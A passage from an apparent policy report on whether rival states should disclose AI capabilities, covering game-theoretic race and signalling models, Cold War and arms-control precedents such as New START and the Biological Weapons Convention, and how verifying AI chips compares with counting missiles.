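The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader first chooses a signal. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If the rival waits, the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage and can choose whether to use it. An aggressive leader would gain V from using it, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival would be worse off if the leader used the advantage than in a preventive war.

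In this model, a leader can't show that it is restrained by sinking costs. Suppose war costs 1 and an aggressive leader would gain 5 from dominating its rival. That leader would pay up to 6 to look restrained, because it would gain the 5 and avoid the war. A restrained leader would pay only up to 1, the cost of the war. So any signal costly enough to deter the aggressive leader is too costly for the restrained one. A bluffer in an ordinary crisis may have to fight a dangerous war if challenged, but an aggressive leader in this model can wait until it faces almost no danger. Costs that the leader will have to pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a base, fail for the same reason. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls these installment costs.

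Tying hands can work if the penalty for using the advantage is at least V. An aggressive leader then has no reason to use it, and the rival has no reason to attack. Both types of leader make the same promise, so the rival still doesn't learn the leader's aims, but it no longer needs to. The rival can learn the leader's type from the promise only if an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it can't use.

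It is hard to see who would impose such a large penalty. As Patell and Guest point out, American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the US profited. Other states normally punish a promise-breaker in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need to deal with them.

A material penalty would avoid some of these problems. The US could house a large number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the US broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest call this an escrow and consider it among the more promising signals. But losing chips that are valuable today might be trivial to a country made vastly richer by AI, and the US might be able to take them back by force. Patell and Guest also doubt that the US would accept such an arrangement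 at present.

The US could instead try to make it impossible for itself to dominate a rival, for example by building only AI systems that lack the necessary capabilities or refuse to help. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also have to be sure that no other powerful system existed, which might require tracking large amounts of compute across the US to rule out secret data centres. A state trying to prove its restraint this way therefore faces the same difficulty as one trying to prove it has no hidden chips.

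Even a sincere promise may not last. Patell and Guest show that the rival attacks if the chance of a restrained leader turning aggressive exceeds the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when that chance is above 10%.

The outlook improves considerably if the rival isn't certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose it puts the chance at 30%. By the same arithmetic, it would wait as long as it thought the chance of the leader then using the advantage was below a third. Patell and Guest regard such uncertainty as realistic, and think several weak measures together might then be enough. They suggest regular diplomacy, which is mostly cheap talk but can show over time whether a government's aims are changing. They also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress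 more say over first strikes. Some measures could backfire. New oversight rules for secret weapons derived from AI might reassure a rival about how the US would use them, but might also lead it to expect such weapons soon.

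## Working out whether disclosure lowers or raises the danger

Even a truthful, well-checked disclosure can do harm. Two governments that learn exactly how strong they both are may avoid fighting over a misjudged balance of power, but they may also rush unsafe AI systems into use because each sees how close the other is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the danger of rushing as a race in which a carelessly built technology can cause a disaster that hurts both states, whichever one built it.

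### The race between safety and speed

Two states compete to build a powerful new technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each has a research capability x, which depends on things like national income and stays fixed during the race. Any capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, is equally likely. Each state chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s.

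The winner then uses the technology. It works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A state that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the loser as a disaster. Enmity may be high because the two states already dislike each other, or because losing this race would leave the loser very vulnerable. Even bitter rivals have little reason to take safety risks for a minor advance, such as a slightly better tank.

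Decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | With a lead of 0.25 | With a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 62% | 73% |
| 6 | 65% | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A state can gain a lead by cutting safety. How much that lead improves its chance of winning depends on the race's decisiveness, which is low when nobody knows which line of research will work and high when the remaining steps are clear. If two equal rivals have the same safety level and one lowers its level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 65% at a decisiveness of 6, but only to 55% at a decisiveness of 2.

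Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, neither state knows its own capabilities or its rival's. In the second, each state knows only its own, which is roughly the position governments are in without disclosure. In the third, each state knows both its own capabilities and its rival's.

### When the better performer always wins

The effect of disclosure is easiest to see when decisiveness is so high that luck doesn't affect who wins. Suppose enmity is 0.9, each state knows the other's capability as well as its own, and the leader is ahead by 0.09. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.41. Winning that way would be worth about 0.41 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

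The leader therefore has to cut safety to 0.1, the level at which the laggard no longer gains by overtaking, and it wins with a 90% chance of disaster. To get ahead, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.01, and a victory worth 0.01 is no better than the 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 it gets by losing.

If the gap is 0.9 instead, the leader can choose full safety and still win. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

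Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman already solved this certain-winner case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), including the version in which each state knows only its own capability. In that version, two states each choose a safety level of x / (1 + η), again capped at 1. A strong state expects to win, so it can be careful. A weak state can win only against another weak state, so it takes more risk. The four pairs below, all with an enmity of 0.9, show how disclosure changes the chance of disaster.

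| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 37% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 79% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 79% | 61% |

Disclosure makes the race safer for the pairs that are far apart and more dangerous for those that are close. Comparing the two formulas gives the dividing line: disclosure helps if the laggard has less than 1 / (1 + η) of the leader's capability, or about 53% here. (A leader strong enough to choose full safety without disclosure is an exception, since openness can't make it any more careful.)

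Governments have to decide whether to disclose before they know which kind of pair they are. The average over all possible pairs is therefore a better guide, and Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Neither knows anything | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
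| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to gamble, and it knows its rival is in the same position. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that at any level of decisiveness, ignorance is never riskier than each state knowing its own capability. But a government can't forget what it knows about its own laboratories, so its practical choice is between the last two columns.

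Disclosure compares less well with secrecy as μ rises, meaning that ability matters more relative to cutting corners. With disclosure, the danger comes from rivals being close in ability, while under secrecy it comes from a weak winner, which requires both states to be weak. If μ is 2, two rivals have a 19% chance of being within 0.2 of each other in ability, but only a 1% chance of both being below 0.2.

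### When luck matters too

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information generally increases the danger, with an exception for openness when μ and enmity are low. But they assumed that the winner of a race is certain, which left out the races where the case for openness is strongest. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosure is safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6 and riskier above it.

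The reason is clearest for two equal rivals who know they are equal. Solving the model for this case gives each a safety level of 2 / (enmity × decisiveness), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, they take full precautions when decisiveness is 2, but their safety level is 0.37 when it is 6 and 0.11 when it is 20. As decisiveness falls, luck matters more and cutting corners gains them less, so they quickly become more careful.

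The danger under secrecy falls more slowly as decisiveness falls. Most of it comes from weak states that know they are weak, and they keep taking risks because their prospects are poor anyway.

The crossover at 6 depends on the values chosen for μ and enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose values at which openness and secrecy are equally dangerous when the winner is certain (49% in both columns above). Openness is worse above 6, but with these values its disadvantage eventually shrinks again. With a higher μ, as in the last two rows of the table, the disadvantage would remain. A government can't measure its own position on any of these scales, so the number is useful mainly for illustrating how much luck has to matter for openness to be safer.

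The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. That fits AI poorly, because a developer in second place can also release a dangerous system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk of disaster depend on the loser's safety level too, the race becomes more dangerous with or without disclosure. Each state then bears more of the risk from its rival's carelessness and gains less from its own caution.

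*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky races, finds that a laggard close behind a very hostile rival may gamble on unsafe technology to gain an advantage, so the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' certain-winner case, by contrast, a perfect tie is the most dangerous position. A hostile laggard close behind is dangerous in both models, but closing the rest of the gap lowers the risk only in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

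Openness about arming can prevent the mistaken attacks that Debs and Monteiro describe, even in a race where it makes accidents more likely. But it can also give away technical secrets or show a rival which data centres to attack, and the race models include neither risk.

### The missile gap, Sputnik and South Africa's bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with cases from the Cold War, which fit it unevenly.

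In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, American officials had learned that the Soviets had only 4, while the US had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the US rushed because it thought it was behind, and that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

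But the US went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. By these figures, it built over 95% of them after learning that it was ahead. It may have learned this too late to stop a programme already under way, or it may have wanted the missiles for other reasons. Either way, the case is weak evidence that disclosure calms a race. The model is also about how safely rivals build, which the number of missiles doesn't measure.

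The case also fits the model poorly because the Soviets were bluffing. In the model, states may not know a rival's capability, but nobody misleads them about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft of the article that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and took their time, but in the published version they describe the Soviets as exaggerating in the hope that the US would give up. The case is better evidence of how a bluff can hurt the bluffer than of the effects of secrecy.

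Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. President Eisenhower had underestimated the Soviet programme and treated the American one with little urgency. After the launch revealed how advanced the Soviets were, he prioritised the delayed Vanguard project. An American satellite launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. The model predicts this response when two close rivals learn how close they are.

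There is good evidence for haste but weaker evidence for greater danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the space race was less risky than many other technology races, and a failed satellite launch is not a disaster for every state. They treat the gap in the space race as small and public, and the gap in the missile race as large and hidden, although the same two governments were in both races at the same time. It is hard to tell how much of the American reaction in late 1957 was to the satellite and how much was to the missiles.

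South Africa has been cited as an example of secrecy preventing a race. It worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had six by 1990, then dismantled them. No rival built a bomb in response. The US suspected a weapons programme and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but the wider international reaction was moderate.

Secrecy probably helped South Africa avoid a stronger reaction. But Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to illustrate a race with a capable leader and a small gap, and it isn't clear who that leader was. The superpowers had owned nuclear weapons for decades, and South Africa wasn't racing them. Its neighbours may also have lacked the means to build a bomb, whatever they knew about South Africa's programme.

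The atomic bomb programme of the Second World War is more useful for showing how decisiveness changes. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and greatly increased spending. Fear of a German bomb pushed the work forward, but reassuring news about a rival doesn't always slow a project. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose.

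### Trading knowledge for restraint

States often prefer secrecy even when openness would make both safer. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) modeled two states that begin with no secrets, invest in arms and then bargain. They found that each state has reasons to keep the other guessing about how much it has armed, even though this creates a risk of war. They use this result to explain why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

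The earlier bargaining example, in which A offers 0.5 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one, shows how this can happen. If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 0.5, and B could save money by not arming and still take the 0.5. If A were sure that B hadn't armed, it would offer 0.2, and B could arm in secret and get 0.5 by fighting. As long as arming costs less than 0.3, neither belief can last, and B does best by staying unpredictable. B would lose that advantage by disclosing, so it will probably want something in return.

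In the working paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which a laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares something older, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes its research, the race starts again.

Such a pact may work only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. Higher stakes can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing in this example from 4 to 1, the leader was unwilling to share at any gap.

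Sharing knowledge with the laggard can persuade it to stop racing where paying it would fail. If the leader pays money, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. In practice, the leader may refuse to share knowledge because it would also help a laggard that broke the deal.

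A deal doesn't always require perfect monitoring. In one variant of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and in another, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. Some deals still hold in both variants, especially if the final breakthrough is probably a long way off.

Stafford and Trager see a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Researchers disagree about how much the treaty contributed to this, and some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Separating ordinary knowledge from dangerous knowledge may be even harder for AI than for nuclear technology.

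### When disclosure is worth advising

A government should first estimate decisiveness. It can ask its researchers how much a small lead, or a small cut in safety testing, would improve its chance of reaching the next major capability first. If they think it would help very little, the model favours openness even when the gap is unknown. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness for new fields and early research, and secrecy for the final stages of a race. They regarded talk of imminent human-level AI as hype and cited experts who thought it was decades away. Someone who expects it within a few years, by methods already in use, should be less confident in openness.

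If decisiveness is high, the advice depends on the gap and the enmity. The dividing line from the certain-winner case gives a rough rule:

| Enmity | Disclosure lowers the danger if the laggard has less than |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77% of the leader's capability |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 53% |
| 1.0 | 50% |

Disclosure is suitable for more pairs of rivals when enmity is lower. Agreements that reduce how much the losing state would lose, such as guarantees of its independence, could make later exchanges of figures safer.

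Real gaps may be small. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 role-playing games in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and players running companies tended to stress safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. These are the facilitators' recollections of a game they designed, so they are weak evidence of how likely a close finish is, but they suggest that people in a close race will neglect safety, as the model assumes.

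The two sides would do better to agree on regular disclosure early, while decisiveness is low and neither has much to gain from a small lead, than to wait until they know the gap and disclose only if it is large. If both followed the second policy, each could infer from the other's refusal to disclose that the race was close. They would also need to decide in advance what happens if the figures show they are nearly level, for example by tying the exchange to a minimum standard of safety testing.

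Compute figures show the gap in capability only roughly. Armstrong and colleagues observe that AI developers know fairly well what resources they have, but not how hard the remaining problems are or which methods will solve them. A developer can therefore know exactly how many chips it has without knowing its own capability as the model defines it. Exchanging chip counts would give both sides partial knowledge, and the models don't show whether that is safer than ignorance or full knowledge.

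A large gap in national compute can hide a much smaller gap between the leading projects. Epoch AI estimates that China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the US. If China put 60% of its compute into one project, and the largest American project had 20% of the American total, the Chinese project would have about 43% as much compute as its rival. Nobody knows whether capability is proportional to compute, but if it were, algorithms that were 30% more efficient would raise the Chinese project's capability to about 56% of its rival's, just past the point at which disclosure becomes dangerous at an enmity of 0.9. Both governments could publish accurate national totals and still not know whether they had passed that point.

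## What earlier exchanges of military information achieved

Rival governments have exchanged figures on weapons and troops since the Cold War. Some arrangements consist of yearly forms that nobody checks, while others let inspectors count the warheads on a missile of their choice. Several have lasted for decades, but that is limited evidence of success because an arrangement can last simply by requiring little of anyone. Better evidence would be that a government learned something it couldn't have found out alone, or that a state behaved differently because of the exchange.

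### Yearly reports on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. To make up for this, its members agreed in 1986 to send each other yearly reports, and they expanded the reporting forms in an annex to the BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992). States now report on their high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories, relevant laws and any past weapons programme. They can also tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" on a cover page.

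The Soviet Union took part in the yearly exchange of reports under the Biological Weapons Convention while breaking the treaty. In September 1992, a Russian deputy foreign minister admitted that an offensive biological programme had run from 1946 until March 1992 (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The reports began in 1987 and overlapped with the programme for about five years without stopping or exposing it. Western governments learned of the programme's scale largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

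The U.S. State Department (2025) considers several later reports false or incomplete. According to its yearly review of arms control compliance, Russia keeps reporting "nothing new to declare" about biological defence and has never mentioned its military sites. China has reported every year since 1989 without naming two facilities where the US believes it once made biological weapons. North Korea reported in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to declare, and hasn't reported since. These are one government's accusations against its rivals, and Russia and China deny having such weapons programmes. No one is responsible for checking the reports, so they can't settle the matter, and a state that files a false one risks little more than an accusation.

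Official accounts contradict each other even on which countries have reported, although every member has access to all the reports. The State Department wrote in April 2025 that Iran had sent only two reports since 2011, in 2016 and 2021. But in a background paper for a UN conference that September, the treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), lists Iran among the countries that reported in at least three of the past five years.

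Fewer than half of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) reported in any year before 2021, but the record is now 113 out of 189. Even so, Shearer, Potter and colleagues judge in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024) that the reports have not meaningfully increased confidence that states are obeying the treaty. They interviewed 53 experts, most of them from national delegations, and several doubted that a state would report anything incriminating. The experts also described innocent errors, for instance because countries disagree about what counts as biological defence.

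The reports seem to help the governments that write them, though this is different from reassuring a rival. Many officials told Shearer and colleagues that by collecting the information they had learned what research was going on in their own country and whom to ask about it.

### Troops and exercises in Europe

The Vienna Document, which the countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe last revised in 2011, adds some checking. Every December, each state gives the others data on its forces in Europe. It must announce exercises at least 42 days ahead if they involve 9,000 troops or more, and invite observers if they involve 13,000. Other states can ask it to explain unusual military activity, and together they can inspect its territory up to three times a year. These commitments are political and not legally binding.

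The Vienna Document faced a severe test in early 2022, when Russian forces gathered in Belarus to invade Ukraine. The US State Department found that Belarus did not announce the build-up accurately and on time, invite observers from all the participating states, or consult in good faith when its Baltic neighbours asked for an explanation. Russia ignored a similar request from Ukraine.

The silence was informative, because a state holding a harmless exercise could have reassured its neighbours by answering. But it added little to the satellite images, which had already shown the build-up. Russia also had an excuse for refusing visits, since it had paused them during the pandemic. Neither Russia nor Poland had lifted its pause by the end of 2024.

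The Vienna Document didn't change Russia's behaviour when it mattered most, and Russia faced little penalty beyond complaints for breaking it. The invasion brought heavy sanctions, but Russia would have faced those even if it had announced its troops correctly. The document may have prevented misunderstandings about ordinary exercises in calmer years, but that would be hard to prove.

It remains in force, but some states don't supply their data. Russia last supplied its annual data in December 2021 and later justified stopping by pointing out that other states had suspended their commitments to it. Kyrgyzstan hasn't supplied data since 2014, and Uzbekistan hasn't since 2003. Neither of those two seems to have been hiding preparations for a war, so an outsider can't treat every missing declaration as a warning.

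### Notice of missile launches

In 1988, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile and to give the launch and impact areas. This was meant to keep either side from mistaking a test for an attack. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extended the idea to other ballistic missiles and to space rockets. More than 140 states have joined this voluntary code, but China hasn't.

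Russia and the US kept notifying each other of ballistic missile launches while other exchanges collapsed. When Russia suspended its main nuclear treaty with the US in 2023, it promised to keep sending these notices, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. The US did the same and also kept announcing its major nuclear exercises, according to the Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) note that American officials could point to the Russian notices as a reassuring sign during the war in Ukraine.

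Both sides have good reasons to give truthful launch notices. Early-warning satellites detect a launch almost at once, so the receiver can check a notice without access to the other's territory. An unannounced launch might also provoke a response against the state that launched it. But the notices don't limit what anyone can build or test, so their survival is weak evidence that the same governments would be honest about something they wanted to hide.

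No one knows whether these exchanges have prevented a war, since a false alarm that never happened leaves no record. They can also fail for mundane reasons. In January 1995, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the crews.

### Counting missiles and warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, involved far more checking. New START limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers from 2018. It required a database of the numbers, types and locations of these weapons, notices of changes, and inspections to confirm the data, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains.

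New START's lists, notices and inspections supported each other. Every missile had its own serial number, and the two governments exchanged complete lists twice a year. If Russia moved a missile from a base to a repair plant, it had to notify the US. American inspectors could then choose a base at short notice, compare what they found with the list, pick one missile and count the warheads on it. The two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by June 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

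A few inspections can discourage cheating even though they cover a small share of the missiles. Suppose that a state with 400 missiles secretly adds one warhead to 40 of them. It gains 40 warheads, less than 3% of the limit. If ten inspections a year each examine one missile at random, the chance of catching at least one of the altered missiles is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A state caught this way would risk losing the treaty and giving its rival a reason to add warheads of its own, all for a small gain.

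The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that both countries got most of the information they needed from their own satellites and other monitoring systems. They learned from the exchanged data what they should expect to see, and inspectors could look under a missile's nose cone, where satellites can't.

It is hard to show that exchanging military information changed how many weapons the United States and Russia kept. Both cut their arsenals, and Russia credited New START with significant reductions and greater predictability even in its statement on the treaty's end. But the end of the Cold War had also given both governments political and financial reasons to disarm. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* describes Russia as treating confidence-building measures as part of a cooperative relationship, which became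 more hostile in the 2000s. Better relations may have produced both the reductions and the exchange of information.

### What happened when the inspections stopped

Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023. The U.S. State Department (2025) told Congress that Russia then stopped providing notices and data updates, and that it had already refused to convene the commission where the two sides settled disputes. The US withheld its own detailed data in March 2023. The U.S. State Department (2023) announced that in June the US suspended daily notices, closed its sites to inspectors and stopped sharing measurements from missile test flights.

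Both governments said they would still respect the limits, which allowed a rough test of how useful the checks had been. In September 2022, Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. For 2024, the US could say only that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. The US remained highly confident that there had been no large breach.

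The main loss was precise knowledge of warhead numbers. Satellite images still showed silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, expected confidence in the warhead limit to keep falling without notices and inspections.

Russia apparently didn't rush to exceed the limits once the inspectors were gone. The inspections may therefore have informed the US more than they restrained Russia. But Russia might have held back because two years is a short time to enlarge a nuclear arsenal, because it was fighting an expensive war, or because the US could have responded by putting more warheads on its own missiles.

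New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) points out that no binding limits remain and no negotiations on new ones are under way. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year. On the day the treaty ended, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2026) complained that the US had never formally replied, and declared both sides free of their obligations. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has since said that Russia will stay within the limits as long as the US does, Fox News reported. The US can check this only with its own intelligence. The separate agreement on launch notices did not lapse with the treaty, but those notices don't show how many warheads Russia has.

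### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea submitted its first full declaration in May 1992 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb needs, and said it had separated it from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors visited the declared site at Yongbyon, wiped surfaces to collect dust and took samples of plutonium and waste. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, which then begins to build up again. Inspectors can therefore date the separation from the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241, which is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three.

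The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas a single operation would have given one date. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation. The IAEA could tell that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, but not whether the difference was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

In February 1993, the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites where American satellite images suggested that North Korea was hiding waste. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US considered bombing Yongbyon. The crisis ended in 1994, when North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production there in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

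The check caught North Korea's false declaration, but this didn't lead straightforwardly to punishment. The country came close to war, then entered a deal that offered it substantial benefits. Under the deal, its plutonium plant stood idle until the agreement broke down in 2002. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon four years later.

### Iraq's denial

In December 2002, Iraq supplied a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which said it had no banned weapons left. That central claim was true, but Iraq's enemies didn't believe it. The UN Security Council had demanded a complete account of Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and had warned that false statements or omissions would count as a further breach of its obligations.

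UN inspectors had returned to Iraq on 27 November. Their organisation, UNMOVIC, had compiled a list of unresolved questions, starting with earlier inspectors' attempts at a material balance. The inspectors added up what Iraq had made or imported, subtracted what it could show it had used or destroyed, and asked what had happened to the rest. One air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Iraq might have hidden the missing bombs, or the old records might have been wrong.

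Iraq couldn't clear this up because it had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records. It had also lied before, denying until 1995 that it had an offensive biological weapons programme. Saddam Hussein may have wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had such weapons.

The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. Iraq also destroyed dozens of missiles that the inspectors judged to have too long a range. The US and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway. The US-led Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them (Guthrie, Hart and Kuhlau, *Chemical and biological warfare developments and arms control*).

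The earlier example of secret arming shows how reliable a search of Iraq may have needed to be. In that example, A attacks if it puts the chance that B is arming above 40%. If A starts out 90% sure, a search that finds nothing will change its decision only if the search would have found at least about 93% of hidden programmes. Few searches of a whole country are that reliable. The American government may also have had reasons to invade that no declaration or better evidence could have removed.

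### Arms and AI chips compared

AI chips differ from missiles in ways that affect almost every part of these arrangements:

| | Missiles and warheads under New START | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | At most 1,550 deployed warheads on each side | Probably millions in each of the US and China |
| Owner | The armed forces | Mostly companies, which may rent them out or rent others abroad |
| Use | Military | The same chip can serve a hospital, an advertiser or an army |
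| Pace of change | A missile can stay in service for decades | China's official compute total rose 146% in one year |
| What satellites show | Silos, submarines and bombers | Large data centres, but not the chips inside or what they are running |

A notice system like New START's would be unworkable for individual chips. The treaty allowed each side 800 launchers, so the 25,000 notices amount to more than one per launcher per year. At the same rate, a million chips would generate over a million notices a year, so states would have to report whole buildings or large shipments instead.

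Random inspection carries over better to chips, because the chance of finding a false entry depends on how many items are inspected and what share of entries are false, not on the total number of items. If 10% of entries were false, ten random samples would be as likely to expose one among a million chips as among 400 missiles. Small errors may also matter less with chips. If a state hid 1% of a million H100s, those 10,000 chips would need about four years for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

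Under START, another useful precedent, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and monitored the missiles that came out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes inspections of chip factories among its ten ways to verify an AI agreement. There are far fewer advanced chip factories than data centres, but the most important ones are in Taiwan, which would have to agree to any inspections.

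New START's confidentiality rule would also suit AI. It barred each government from publishing the other's detailed data, although each could release its own totals. Companies might accept a similar rule more readily than public disclosure, but they would still have to let a foreign government see their data. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) points out that most developers of AI models aren't governments, so many measures will need companies to take part. An American president could order an air base to admit Russian inspectors, but would probably need new laws to make a private data centre admit Chinese inspectors.

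Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, and a state that doesn't announce a launch risks having it mistaken for an attack. Neither is true of a large training run. A report about an AI agent that has broken into another country's networks is more like a launch notice, because the victim can compare the report with what it finds on those networks.

AI has more in common with the subject of the BWC, the least successful of these exchanges. Like AI research, biological research is spread among companies, universities and the military, and the same equipment can serve medicine or weapons. Shearer and colleagues heard that laboratory size and staff numbers have become poorer guides to what a programme can do, because work that once needed large facilities no longer does. Better algorithms could make chip counts less informative in the same way. Because chips can be counted, a declaration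 of chip numbers could still be much easier to check than a BWC report, though a declaration of what the chips are used for might not be.

AI also has no equivalent of North Korea's americium, because a chip bears no lasting physical mark of what it calculated during a training run. Operators can delete or alter ordinary records. Shoker and colleagues observe that lying is easier when a technology reveals little about how its owner plans to use it.

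AI verification could run into the same problem as Iraq's missing records, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years and governments will need to account for the old ones. If a country retired 200,000 chips a year and lost track of a tenth of them, 100,000 would be missing after five years. A rival might suspect a secret data centre when the chips had gone to scrap dealers. Missing chips would become less dangerous as newer ones outpaced them, whereas the plutonium in a bomb remains usable for decades. Still, recording serial numbers and disposals from the start would cost little, and later inspections could not fully reconstruct those records.

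## Choosing what to declare and what to withhold

An inventory of chips detailed enough to reassure a rival could also show it where to strike. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. They don't think fear of cheating is a sufficient explanation, because a state could let its rival look everywhere to prove that it isn't arming, and fear of cheating doesn't explain why states refuse to do that.

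### When no level of openness works

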